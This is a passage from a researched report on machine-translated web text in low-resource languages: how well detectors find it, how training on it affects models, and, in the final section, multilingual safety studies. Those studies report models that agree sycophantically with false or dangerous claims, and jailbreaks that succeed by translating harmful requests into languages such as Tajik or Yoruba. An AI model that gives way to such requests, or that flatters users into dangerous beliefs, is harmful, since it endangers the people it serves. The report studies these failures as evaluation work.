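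Both detectors did worse on unfamiliar translation systems. In English and Spanish, their detection rates were 6 to 12 percentage points lower for the three commercial models than for the four open models whose output they were trained on. The gap appeared in all 20 comparisons, which covered both detectors, every type of text, and both single sentences and passages.

The commercial models are probably also better translators, which could explain part of the drop. On passages, mDeBERTa caught 88% of the translations in the lowest quality band but only 55% in the highest. However, quality made little difference to XLM-R on passages or to either detector on single sentences, and in those cases the detectors still caught fewer translations from the unfamiliar systems. Unfamiliarity therefore probably makes translations harder to detect, apart from any effect of quality.

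This makes the good results in Afrikaans less impressive, because the Swahili and Afrikaans tests included only the four familiar systems. Web pages contain the output of many programs from many years. Some older programs made crude mistakes that might be easy to spot, but a detector trained on recent models' output may not have learned to detect them.

Every text in the study is a translation, so the scores measure how well a detector distinguishes machine translations from human ones. A developer cleaning web text, however, mostly needs to distinguish machine translations from untranslated text. This may be easier, since human translations also carry over some habits of the source language. But a detector trained on European legislation might flag a native speaker's forum post because it looks unlike its human examples. The researchers also could not rule out that some of their human translations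 were machine output corrected by a person.

Detectors for AI-written text are not a good substitute. Ozaman tested four of them on machine translations from Russian into Kazakh, after adjusting each to flag about 1% of human passages. The detectors flagged between 0.3% and 17% of the translations. One flagged 99% of the passages that familiar AI models had written from scratch, but only 8% of the translations. A translation takes its content and structure from a human text, so it may lack many of the features these detectors rely on.

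### What a filter removes

A filter's usefulness depends on how much human text it removes as well as how many translations it catches. Suppose half of a collection of 1,000 documents is machine-translated, and a detector catches 30% of the translations but wrongly flags 20% of the human text. Filtering would remove 150 translations and 100 human documents. A general language model achieved roughly these detection rates in the better English tests.

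The filter removes 150 of the 500 translated documents and 100 of the 500 human-written ones. That leaves 350 translated and 400 human-written documents, so the developer loses a fifth of the human text and lowers the translation share only from 50% to 47%.

The trained detectors would do better if their error rates on passages held for whole documents from the web. The table applies some of those rates to the same 1,000 documents:

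| Detector and test | Machine output caught | Human text wrongly flagged | Translated documents left | Human documents left | Translation share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The example above | 30% | 20% | 350 | 400 | 47% |
| mDeBERTa, Swahili conversation | 64% | 40% | 181 | 301 | 38% |
| XLM-R, Swahili conversation | 87% | 19% | 67 | 407 | 14% |
| mDeBERTa, Afrikaans FLORES+ | 98% | 4% | 11 | 481 | 2% |

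The detector in the last row would be an excellent filter, and the one in the third row might be worth using. But two detectors with the same training data gave very different results on the same Swahili text, and a developer without a labelled test set could not tell which one to trust.

The result also depends on how much of the collection is translated. If only 50 of the 1,000 documents were translations, the detector in the third row would remove about 43 of them along with 177 human-written documents, so four out of five deletions would be mistakes. A developer therefore needs a rough idea of a language's translation share before deciding whether to filter, and nobody has measured that share for most low-resource languages.

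Losing a fifth of the human text matters little in English, where developers already discard much of what they collect. In the Yiddish part of mC4, it would mean losing about 12,000 of the 60,587 pages from known Yiddish sources. The losses also may not be random. If a detector mistakes informal or unusual writing for machine output, the filtered collection will contain less of the language that is hardest to find elsewhere.

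A detector usually gives each text a score, and developers can reduce the losses by raising the score a text needs to count as machine-made. Ozaman did this with one detector and reduced its false flags from 7.6% to 0.8% of human passages, but the detector then caught only 84% of the text from unfamiliar AI models, down from 95%. Setting the cut-off requires a sample of text known to be human-written. Ozaman used 391 passages and calculated that, with so few, a cut-off meant to flag 1% of human text could flag anywhere from 0.4% to 2.6%. Even a sample that size would be hard to collect in many small languages.

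Another option is to label suspicious documents instead of deleting them. Burchell and colleagues publish the genre classifier's labels and confidence scores so developers can decide what to leave out. They apply the classifier only to the roughly 100 languages that its underlying model, XLM-R, was pretrained on, so many of the smallest languages in the collection have no labels.

### Rules written by an AI agent

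Language models may be more useful for finding suspicious websites than for judging texts one at a time. In the Slovak audit by Šuppa and colleagues, each run of the AI agent cost less than $3. The rules it produced can check all of FineWeb2's Slovak documents in under a second because they use only web addresses and other information stored alongside the text. Using the same model to classify every document would cost about $12,000 to $90,000.

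The agent's only rule for machine translation selects every page whose address begins with "slo.". The agent had noticed hundreds of unrelated websites, some apparently hijacked, that carried the same health and lifestyle articles at these addresses. The addresses also contained Russian words in Latin letters, and the agent concluded that someone had translated a set of Russian articles into Slovak and probably other languages. The agent described the Slovak as fluent, so a detector that examined only the wording could easily have missed these pages.

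Deleting these pages may not improve the collection. The native speaker found most of this network's pages acceptable. The pages are few but long, so deleting them would remove 3.2% of the words.

A later run with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, found a much larger group of 903,273 suspected translations, or 3.4% of the collection. These pages are on foreign websites, in sections whose addresses begin with "sk.", the usual code for Slovak. Nobody has checked a sample of them. If they are machine translations, the first rule found less than a tenth of the machine-translated pages in the collection. Even both rules together would miss any translations at ordinary addresses.

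The HPLT project both removes machine translations and produces them. Oepen and colleagues describe machine-translating very good English documents to create extra training text for languages that have too little. Unlike a crawler, they can choose the source texts and the translation system.

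## What does training on translated text do to a model?

Translated text can make a language model better or worse, depending mainly on what the model would otherwise have been trained on. A model trained only on translations predicts native text less well than one trained on the same amount of native writing. But many languages do not have enough native writing, and adding translations of good English text usually improves a model. The translations that end up in web crawls by accident are probably less useful, though none of these experiments measured their effect directly.

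### Measuring how well a model predicts text

Many of the experiments measure perplexity, which is a score for how much a text surprises a model. Before each word, the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came. For a text of N words, the formula is:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum of the logarithms of those N probabilities)

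Perplexity equals one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the words in a text, and lower is better. Suppose a model gives the three words of a short sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. If it had given the last word a probability of 1/64, the perplexity would have been 8.

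Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, can reveal the effects of translationese when it is measured on native text. A model that learned Spanish from word-for-word translations would often predict "her hand" where Spanish writers put "the hand", so its perplexity on ordinary Spanish would be higher. But perplexity also rises when a text's topic is rare in the training data, so a high score alone doesn't show that the model learned unnatural grammar.

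### Translations in place of native text

*Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of harm. Kunz trained small models on English text translated from 24 other languages. Developers usually translate out of English, but translating into it let her use the many good English tests.

Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, translated web pages from FineWeb2. Kunz's own models each had 125 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns, and she trained each on either 100 megabytes or 1 gigabyte of text. For comparison, she trained models on the same amounts of native English web text.

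The table gives results for the native text and four of the source languages. Each item in the grammar test pairs a correct sentence with one that contains a mistake, and a model gets the pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training text | Perplexity on web text (100 MB) | Perplexity on web text (1 GB) | Grammar test (1 GB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
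| Native English | 29.1 | 15.3 | 75.4% |
| Translated from Swedish | 38.2 | 21.0 | 74.4% |
| Translated from Swahili | 42.8 | 22.6 | 72.8% |
| Translated from Tamil | 46.8 | 25.2 | 73.5% |
| Translated from Javanese | 47.0 | 24.7 | 69.0% |

None of the models trained on the 24 translated texts matched the one trained on native English on any perplexity test. More data helped every model but did not close the gap. On web text, the gap between native English and the best translated text, from Swedish, shrank from 9.2 points to 5.7, but it grew from 32% to 37% in relative terms because all the scores fell.

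The web test favours the native model, whose training text came from the same collection as the test. On passages from Wikimedia's news, travel and textbook sites, the best models trained on translated text had perplexities only 5% to 13% higher than the native model's. Some of the remaining gap may reflect subject matter, since a page translated from Swedish is still likely to be about Swedish topics. Kunz acknowledges that her experiment does not separate the effects of language and content.

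The grammar results are less affected by topic. With 100 megabytes of text, models trained on translations from Swedish, Tamil and Northern Sámi did slightly better than the native model. With 1 gigabyte, none did better. Translated text therefore showed a drawback for grammar only when the models had enough text to learn grammar reasonably well.

Perplexity tended to be lower for source languages that Gemma translates well, with correlations of about −0.8. Grammar scores were higher when the source language had a sentence structure similar to English, and translation quality did not predict them. Both patterns are discouraging for a language like Khmer, because programs translate into it badly and it differs greatly from English. Kunz expects translation into low-resource languages to do more harm than she found in English.

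### Translations where native text is scarce

Other researchers have found translated text very useful. In an early experiment, *Do Not Worry if You Do Not Have Data*, Doshi, Dabre and Bhattacharyya (2024) used IndicTrans2, a translation system for Indian languages, to translate English web pages into Hindi and Gujarati. They then trained models of 85 million parameters for Hindi and 28 million for Gujarati.

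They also tried filtering the translations. They trained a very small model on native text, had it calculate the perplexity of each translated document, and used the scores to weed out bad ones. Finally, they gave some models a little native text at the end of training, equal to 10% of what the models had already seen. The scores below are averages over tests of understanding, such as classifying news articles:

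| Training text | Hindi | Gujarati |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Native | 77.6 | 80.0 |
| Translated, unfiltered | 74.3 | 77.7 |
| Translated, filtered | 76.6 | 79.6 |
| Translated, filtered, plus 10% native | 77.5 | 80.2 |

Doshi and colleagues found that models trained on filtered translations and some native text did about as well as models trained on native text alone, although the first group had slightly more training. But a model they trained on English translated from Hindi was worse at judging whether sentences were grammatical. It scored 34.0, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfection 100, while a model trained on native English scored 40.3. Adding native text raised the lower score only to 35.8. This agrees with Kunz's later findings on grammar.

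Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, tried the idea on a much larger scale. They started with 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of English web pages selected for educational value. They translated the pages sentence by sentence into nine languages with NLLB-200-1.3B, a fairly small model that covers 200 languages. They then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 1.5 trillion tokens of the translations and the English originals.

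They compared it with small models from Meta, Alibaba and Google on tests of reasoning and understanding. The figures are average accuracies:

| Model | Nine non-English languages | French | Swahili | Welsh |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on translations | 43.8% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.2 | 40.4% | 44.1% | 38.3% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 42.3% | 48.7% | 38.0% | 31.8% |
| Gemma | 43.8% | 49.8% | 40.2% | 32.3% |

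The new model beat Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 on average and tied with Gemma, which has twice as many parameters. Llama 3.2 had trained on six times as much text and Qwen2.5 on twelve times as much. The new model led by the most in Swahili and Welsh, the two low-resource languages, while Qwen2.5 and Gemma did better in French.

This comparison of finished models was not a controlled experiment, because the companies' models differ from the new one in many ways besides the use of translated text, including how much of their training was in Swahili or Welsh. The result shows that a developer can build a competitive model mostly from translations, but not that translations are better than an equal amount of native text.

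### Larger experiments and current practice

*MultiSynt/MT* (2026) compares translated text with native text more directly. The project used several open translation models to translate 100 billion tokens of high-quality English web text into 36 languages, producing about 4.8 trillion tokens in total. Models trained on these translations matched the final scores of models trained on native text from HPLT 2.0 after only about 28 billion tokens, and they kept improving up to 100 billion.

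*KletterMix* (2026) reports a similar result for German, a language with plenty of native text. Models trained on a German translation of a carefully selected English collection did better on German tests than models trained on established German collections. *KORMo* (2025) tested datasets of Korean text that a language model had written from English sources, a looser process than translation. Most of these datasets also produced better models than ordinary Korean web text did.

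Developers are already acting on such results. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes adding both of these German translations to a model's training text, because high-quality native German is much scarcer than high-quality English. The model's English training text also includes translations of good web pages in other languages. Oepen and colleagues have published about 3.3 trillion tokens of their own translations in 36 languages and language variants. They call for closer study of the risks before developers rely on such text.

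### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Kunz compared translations with an equal amount of native text of similar quality. Most of the favourable studies compared models trained on translations of unusually good English text with models trained on ordinary native text, or on little text in the language. Translation can damage a text somewhat and still leave it more useful for training than either alternative.

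The quality of the source text makes a large difference. In *UberWeb* (2026), researchers added translated English documents to unselected web text in low-resource languages. Documents that a classifier had rated as high quality improved the models much more than randomly chosen ones, which helped only marginally. The advantage in *MultiSynt/MT* could therefore come entirely from its better source text, with translation contributing only the change of language.

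Studies differ on how much the translator matters, probably because they measure different things. Kunz found that better translations led to lower perplexity on native text. Wang and colleagues tested models on reasoning in four languages. A model trained on their own translations scored 46.7%, while one trained on translations by Mistral-7B, a general language model that translated longer passages at a time, scored 47.2%. A clumsy translation can still teach a model science, but it is a poor example of how people write. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) reports a related result from a later stage of training, where the largest of several translation models produced the most fluent Norwegian chatbot.

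The tests also favour models trained on translated text. Wang and colleagues used several that were translated from English, including science questions and stories that need an ending, and these contain the same kinds of topics and phrasing as training text translated from English. Kunz cites earlier work which found that translated tests tend to be easier than those written in the language being tested.

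Native text can repair some of the damage, even in small amounts. Wang and colleagues continued training their model on a mixture that included 45 billion tokens of ordinary web text, less than 3% of the total. Its average score on tests of French grammar and vocabulary rose from 65.1% to 74.8%. This moved it from last among the models compared to ahead of Qwen2.5 and Gemma, though still behind models built specifically for French or European languages.

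### Starting with a bad translation

Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, tested whether a model should learn from translations before native text. They translated English text into Indonesian and Tamil with OPUS-MT, a family of small open translation models. They trained models of three sizes, from 124 million to 774 million parameters, on translations only, native text only, or translations followed by native text.

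The Tamil translations were probably very poor. BLEU, a standard score for how closely a translation matches a human one, was 4.6 out of 100 for Tamil, compared with 38.7 for Indonesian. BLEU scores are lower for languages with long, complex words, but 4.6 is low even allowing for that.

The translations still gave the models a useful start. In both languages, models that began with translations predicted native text better than models that had only the same amount of native text. In Tamil, they even did better with 2.5 billion native tokens than the native-only models did with 5 billion. The largest models had these results on tests of grammar, where guessing scores 50%:

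| Training text | Indonesian | Tamil |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Native only | 57.4% | 70.9% |
| Translated only | 49.7% | 62.8% |
| Translated, then native | 54.5% | 72.8% |

In Indonesian, the largest model showed no detectable learning on this test after training on translations alone. Native text then brought most of the improvement, but the model still trailed one that had seen over four times as much native text. The Tamil results are more encouraging, but they varied between model sizes, and the medium native model scored lower than the small one. The order of training may also matter. Native text came last in this experiment and could correct earlier habits, whereas a web crawl mixes native and translated pages.

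Velasco and Roque also tried simplifying the English before translating it, expecting simple sentences to be easier to translate. Models trained on the resulting text were worse at predicting native text, probably because the simplified text was less varied. An accurate translation program can still produce poor training text if it keeps using the same words and constructions.

### Idioms, insults and local knowledge

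Translated text is least useful for teaching a model things that its source text does not contain. In *MultiSynt/MT*, models trained on native Norwegian text did better than models trained on translations at tasks about idioms and local knowledge, in both written forms of the language. But the models trained on translations could do better on Norwegian versions of standard English tests, so a developer who looked only at those tests would miss the weakness in idioms and local knowledge.

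Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in Indonesian. They used a test of everyday reasoning that native speakers wrote from scratch, partly in the colloquial language of Jakarta. Each question has two possible answers, and the model trained on translations scored 48.8%, no better than guessing. Native web text raised the score to 57.6%, above Gemma and Qwen2.5 but below two models built for Southeast Asia.

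The result most relevant to safety is on toxicity detection, the task of recognising abusive language. Velasco and Roque tested this in Indonesian, after training every model on the same translated examples of hateful, rude and acceptable messages. The largest model pretrained only on native text scored 54.7%, the one pretrained only on translations scored 45.2%, and a model with no pretraining scored 41.0%. Adding native text raised the translation-pretrained model's score to 48.3%. But on a test of whether one statement follows from another, both models pretrained on translations beat the native-only one by about five points.

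Insults depend on slang and social context that translated English pages are unlikely to contain, so the difference makes sense. But the native-only model was trained on 4.3 billion tokens of native text, and the model trained on both native and translated text had only 1 billion native tokens. The experiment therefore suggests that models need native text to recognise abuse, not that translated text makes them worse at it. Recognising an insult is also a different skill from refusing a dangerous request, because a request for bomb-making instructions involves much the same ideas in English and Indonesian.

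Translation can also introduce factual errors. 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* quotes an editor who checked some AI-translated articles and found swapped sources and added sentences with no source. One article, about a French Senate election in 1879, had paragraphs based on unrelated material. A model could learn false facts from such pages even if their language were perfect. None of these training experiments measured how often that happens.

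### Are accidental translations as useful?

The favourable experiments used translations that researchers made on purpose. The translations that crawlers collect differ in several ways:

| | Made for training | Collected from the web |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source text | Usually selected for quality | Often cheap articles, judging by the English versions |
| Translator | Chosen and known | Many programs, some of them old |
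| Checking for errors | Developer can compare the translation with its source | Source is usually unknown |
| Amount of native text | Developer can set it | Varies by language and is seldom known |

Source quality matters most, and accidental translations mostly come from poor sources. Thompson and colleagues traced many widely translated sentences to articles that took little expertise to write. The most similar experiment, in *UberWeb*, used translations of randomly chosen English documents, and the benefit was marginal. Accidental translations may help even less, since random English pages are probably better on average than filler written to attract advertising.

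The programs used to translate web pages vary too much in quality to judge as a group. Some are better than the ones Wang and colleagues used, and others could barely handle the language. The Tamil experiment suggests that even poor translations can teach a model something, but assuming the same of text as bad as the Greenlandic Wikipedia's would be risky.

Accidental translations may do better on the last condition. In the Yiddish part of mC4, pages from known Yiddish sources outnumbered machine-translated ones by about four to three. That share of native text is far larger than the one that improved the French of Wang and colleagues' model. With this balance, the native pages could keep a model from taking most of its habits from translations, but a language with few native pages would not have this protection.

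So accidental translations are probably weak training material in most languages, and harmful only where they are very bad or crowd out native text. A direct test would be to train one model on all the Yiddish pages and another on the same pages without the translations. If the second model did better despite having less text, the translations would be doing harm. None of these studies ran this test with translations from a real crawl.

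### Models that learn from their own translations

Harm could also build up over time, because translation programs learn partly from the web, where people publish machine translations that newer programs then learn from. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* reports that volunteers working on Wikipedia editions in four African languages estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. For languages with little other text, those articles could make up much of what the next program learns from.

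Researchers use the term "model collapse" for the decline that results from training models on the output of other models. A model produces common words and constructions slightly too often and rare ones too seldom. A second model trained on its output has fewer examples of rare forms to learn from and produces even fewer. As this repeats, some forms disappear. Vanmassenhove (2025), in *Losing our Tail, Again*, gives an example from her earlier work on translation. When translating the English word "president" into French, translation programs used the masculine *président* more often than the feminine *présidente*. After repeated training on translated output, the feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared.

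Ordinary quality scores can miss this loss. *Self-Vocabularizing Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2025) describes a German-to-English program that trained on its own output for ten rounds. Its BLEU score rose from 34.6 to 36.1 and its fluency improved, while its vocabulary shrank from 10,000 word pieces to 8,702. The method was meant to produce a more compact vocabulary, but the result shows that a program can get better on average while using fewer forms.

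Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested repeated training on larger models by training Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on their own output for ten generations in English, German and Turkish. Compositionality, which is how regularly the meaning of an expression follows from its parts, rose at first and then fell. Selecting output that succeeded at a task prevented the fall, but discarding output at random did not. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It* (2026) likewise reports that such training makes sentence structure less rich. Neither experiment involved a low-resource language.

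Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that model collapse will affect small languages first. They expect generated text to become a larger share of the total in poorer communities, because generating text is cheap everywhere, while publishing human writing takes time and money. They also cite a theoretical model in which cutting a system's error tenfold takes ten times as much data if people wrote all of it, but a hundred times as much if 10% is generated.

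Jarvis and colleagues' own experiment is weak evidence for this. They measured how well GPT-2, an old and mainly English model, predicted text in several languages, then added a few thousand generated samples per language and measured again. The scores shifted more for the languages GPT-2 was weaker in, but they shifted most for Swedish and Polish, which have plenty of text. The researchers call the result preliminary.

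The most dramatic collapses often occur in experiments where each model generation's output replaces all the earlier data. On the web, old human writing remains available and people keep adding more, and some studies find that models stabilise under these conditions. This is less reassuring for a language that had little human writing to begin with.

A model that trains on its own free writing, as in these experiments, gets no new information. A translation usually starts from a text that a person wrote in another language, so it can still supply new facts and ideas, and the greater danger is to wording and grammar. This protection is weaker when the source text is itself a translation. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that information becomes distorted as models translate a text repeatedly, and *Evaluating Language Translation Models by Playing Telephone* (2025) found that quality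 falls faster when different programs take turns. If one program translates a page from English into Russian and another translates the result into Kazakh, the page could lose accuracy at each step, before any model trains on it.

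## Do models behave less safely in low-resource languages?

Most tested models are less safe in low-resource languages than in English, and the gap can be very large in small open models. One such model complied with about 5% of harmful requests in English and 92% in Tajik. There is much less evidence about the newest leading models. At least one appears to be about equally safe in several widely spoken languages, but that finding does not extend to languages like Yoruba or Khmer.

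### The first tests in many languages

In 2023, Yong and colleagues tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, with translated harmful requests. They got harmful answers up to 79% of the time in low-resource languages, but less than 15% of the time in high-resource ones. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies, including early ones like this, which tested models that are now obsolete.

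Two collections of test requests followed in 2024. MultiJail, by Deng and colleagues, covers ten languages, including Swahili, and uses human translations. The team considered both users who come across harmful content by accident and users who try to obtain it. They found that harmful content was about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. The other, XSafety, covers 14 kinds of safety problem.

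Most later tests likewise compare a model's answers to the same translated requests in different languages.

### One model in five languages

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found a very wide gap this way. She tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with the same harmful requests in five languages:

| Language | Native speakers (millions) | Resource class | Harmful requests the model complied with |
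| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 380 | 5 | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 5.1 | 3 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 47 | 2 | 61.5% |
| Bashkir | 1.1 | 1 | 87.9% |
| Tajik | 8.4 | 1 | 92.0% |

The resource classes come from a scale by Joshi and colleagues that runs from 0, for languages with almost no digital text, to 5, for the best-supported ones. The model complied with harmful requests more often in languages with a lower class. The number of speakers explains much less. The model was far less safe in Yoruba than in Belarusian, although Yoruba has nine times as many native speakers.

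Similarity to a larger language may also matter. Belarusian is closely related to Russian, which could have helped the model. Tajik is just as close to Persian but is written in Cyrillic rather than Arabic script, and the model did worst in Tajik. Five languages are too few to separate these influences.

These compliance rates include garbled and useless replies. In Belarusian, the compliance rate was about 24%, but the attack success rate was 16%. The share of dangerous answers in Bashkir and Tajik is therefore probably lower than the compliance rates in the table, though it would have to be much lower to match English.

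Ivanova translated the requests with Google's translation service and checked them herself. She is fluent in Russian and has a background in Turkish and Persian, each related to one of the three languages she added. That is enough to catch many serious mistakes, but not to tell whether a Bashkir speaker would phrase a request that way.

Her Yoruba result is similar to an earlier one. Aziz and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter version of the model failed to refuse 56.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba, and she found 61.5% for a model twice the size. Both studies took their requests from the same collection, PolyRefuse, so their agreement does not show that other requests would give similar results.

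### Fourteen requests in West African languages

Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested a more capable model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in January 2026. He wrote harmful requests in four West African languages instead of translating them from English. The model refused about 90% of requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with roughly two million speakers.

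Each language had only 14 requests, so a single request changes the refusal rate by about seven percentage points. Yoruba and Igala differ by about three refusals, and their order could easily be due to chance. The fall from about 13 refusals in English to about five in Igala is too large to be due to chance alone.

But the test probably exaggerates the fall. The English requests were blunt, while those in the other languages came with cultural or historical framing that made them look more innocent. Faruna reports that the model also refused most English requests with such framing, but he gives no separate figure for them.

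His program also detected refusals by searching for English phrases such as "I can't". If the model refused in Yoruba without using such a phrase, the program would usually count the reply as compliance. The program also treats any reply shorter than 20 words as a likely refusal, which can make it overcount refusals instead.

Faruna also calculates how much of the model's refusal behaviour disappears in each language:

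loss = 1 − (refusal rate in the language ÷ refusal rate in English)

For Igala, this gives 1 − 35/90, or about 0.61. His table gives 0.55, which is the difference between the two rates. The other three languages have the same discrepancy, so his published scores slightly understate the loss as he defines it.

The results are a reason to test the model with more requests and with judges who know the languages. They don't establish how often the model refuses in any of these languages.

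### Replies that neither refuse nor help

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test, with roughly 1,000 requests in each of ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Wolof and Zulu. A language model wrote scenarios set in particular African countries, then two harmful and two harmless requests for each scenario. Native speakers checked the scenarios and labelled the requests. Google's software translated everything from English, and annotators corrected the translations.

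Because each scenario leads to both kinds of request, a model can't do well just by reacting to a sensitive subject. In a scenario about ethnic tension before an election, for example, the model has to distinguish someone who wants to calm the situation from someone who wants to inflame it.

The researchers first tested whether models could recognise the harmful requests. Many chatbots check what users write with a separate filter called a guardrail model. Nearly half of the guardrail models scored 53.1% or less in the African languages, on a measure that combines missed and mistaken labels. About half of the requests are harmful, so random labels would score around 50%. General-purpose models did better than the guardrail models.

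The models that best recognised harmful requests often had larger gaps in performance between English and the African languages. A small gap is not necessarily a good sign, because a filter that does badly in English cannot do much worse in Hausa.

When the researchers examined replies to harmful requests, they found that models often neither refused nor helped, but gave replies too poorly written to be of use. Counting refusals therefore makes a model look less safe than it is, because these replies give the user no dangerous help. Counting successful attacks makes it look safer than it is, because the replies also don't explain what is wrong with the request.

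Errors by automatic judges make this harder to measure. Azime and colleagues trained refusal detectors for these languages that did 43.9% better on average than existing ones. Studies that used older detectors may therefore have mislabelled many replies, so some published gaps could be too large or too small.

Models' poor writing in low-resource languages is also an unreliable safeguard for the future. As models get better at Hausa, their useless replies to harmful requests will become useful unless they also learn to refuse. A model could then become more dangerous in a language while its refusal rate stays the same.

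### Agreeing with false or dangerous claims

A model can be unsafe even when no one asks it for something harmful, for example by agreeing with a user who says that a poisonous home remedy is safe. Researchers call the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts "sycophancy".

In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in six open models and 38 languages. They used 4,950 prompts per language, 150 on each of 33 topics. For each prompt, they compared the perplexity of two prepared replies, one that accepts the user's premise and one that disagrees or declines. They counted a model as sycophantic on a prompt if the agreeing reply had the lower perplexity.

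The method doesn't require a model to write anything, so it works even if the model cannot write a coherent sentence in the language. But it requires detailed probabilities that closed models do not provide, so the study covers only open models, with 7 to 24 billion parameters.

The researchers sorted the languages into three groups of their own, which differ from the tiers based on Common Crawl. Their low-resource group includes Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. The last group consists of five languages that are almost absent from the data used to train models to follow instructions, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese. The table shows how often each model preferred the agreeing reply:

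| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Almost absent languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Every model did worst in the last group. In the low-resource group, Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M did about as well as in high-resource languages. Sarvam-M's developers designed it for Indian languages, several of which are in that group. Its result suggests that developers' effort can make a model behave well in a language with relatively little text, but the benefit did not extend to Khmer or Lao.

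Shah and colleagues also compared topics. Four of the 33 concern clear dangers, including illegal activities and substance use, and 17 are neutral, such as technology and entertainment. For most models, the gap between the first and last groups of languages was about the same on dangerous topics as on neutral ones. Mistral 7B's gap, for example, was 28.8 percentage points on dangerous topics and 29.0 on neutral ones. If safety training gave extra protection on dangerous topics, the gap should be smaller on them. Several models preferred the agreeing reply more than 70% of the time on dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

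Guessing could explain many of these results more simply than the collapse of safety training that Shah and colleagues infer. A model that could not read Khmer would choose between the two replies more or less at random and agree about half the time. The averages in the last group range from 35% to 57%, so most models could be closer to guessing. Guessing would also produce a similar gap on every topic.

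It would not produce agreement rates above 70%, but a difference in wording might. If the agreeing replies tend to use more common words than the refusals, a model that understands neither will still assign them a higher probability. The test is therefore convincing evidence that these models lose the ability to choose the better reply, but weaker evidence that they would encourage a Khmer speaker to do something dangerous.

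Two student volunteers per language checked the translations. They agreed with each other about 90% of the time, which shows that their ratings were consistent but not how many translations were good.

Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Inuwa-Dutse that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, answering in Hausa, described toxic local products as safe for people. The same model almost never complied with the translated harmful requests used by Neuwinger and colleagues. A model can refuse nearly all requests that sound dangerous and still give dangerous advice when an innocent question requires local knowledge.

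### Do models refuse harmless requests more often?

A model that understands a language badly might refuse too much as well as too little. For example, Aziz and colleagues found that a small Qwen model refused two in five harmless requests in Yoruba. But they describe the usual failure as selective rather than random, because models still answer harmless requests in low-resource languages but often answer harmful ones too.

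Stronger models rarely refuse ordinary questions in any language. *HealMed* (2026) reports how often four commercial models refused medical questions in nine languages, with 3,600 answers per model. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the questions overall, but 1.5% in Swahili, 2.0% in Zulu, and none in English or German. If each language had 400 questions, 14 of its 16 refusals were in Swahili or Zulu.

The difference had almost disappeared in newer models. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the questions, or about two, and Gemini-3-Flash refused none. The study counted only explicit refusals that contained no useful information, so a vague or evasive answer in Zulu would not appear in these figures.

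Medical questions are also a fairly easy test, because models are more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how a historical poisoner escaped suspicion. Low refusal rates on ordinary questions do not show how a model handles such requests in Zulu.

### How consistent is the pattern?

Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of safety in multilingual or low-resource settings, selected from about 1,500 papers. They describe a consistent pattern of weaker safety in low-resource languages but do not combine the results into an overall figure. One study they cite found that safety declined steadily as resources decreased across 12 Indic languages. Another compared ten languages and found that the low-resource ones were more vulnerable.

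The number of studies makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Many of the tests started from English requests, so a flaw in those requests or their translations could affect several results at once. The review covers only papers in English, and its search terms, such as "jailbreak" and "adversarial attack", favour papers about failures. Researchers who tested a model in Swahili and found nothing wrong may also have been less likely to publish.

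The pattern has exceptions. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B complied with more harmful requests in English than in the average translated version. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which deliberate attacks succeeded far more often in Polish than in English, though Polish has plenty of web text. Still, publication bias could hardly explain gaps as large as those in Bashkir and Tajik, and several teams have found large gaps with different models.

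The evidence covers only a small share of the world's languages. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies published up to June 2025 and counted 111 languages in their safety datasets. By comparison, the Apertus models were trained on more than 1,000 languages. Chinese appeared in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18, but Burmese and Tagalog in only one each.

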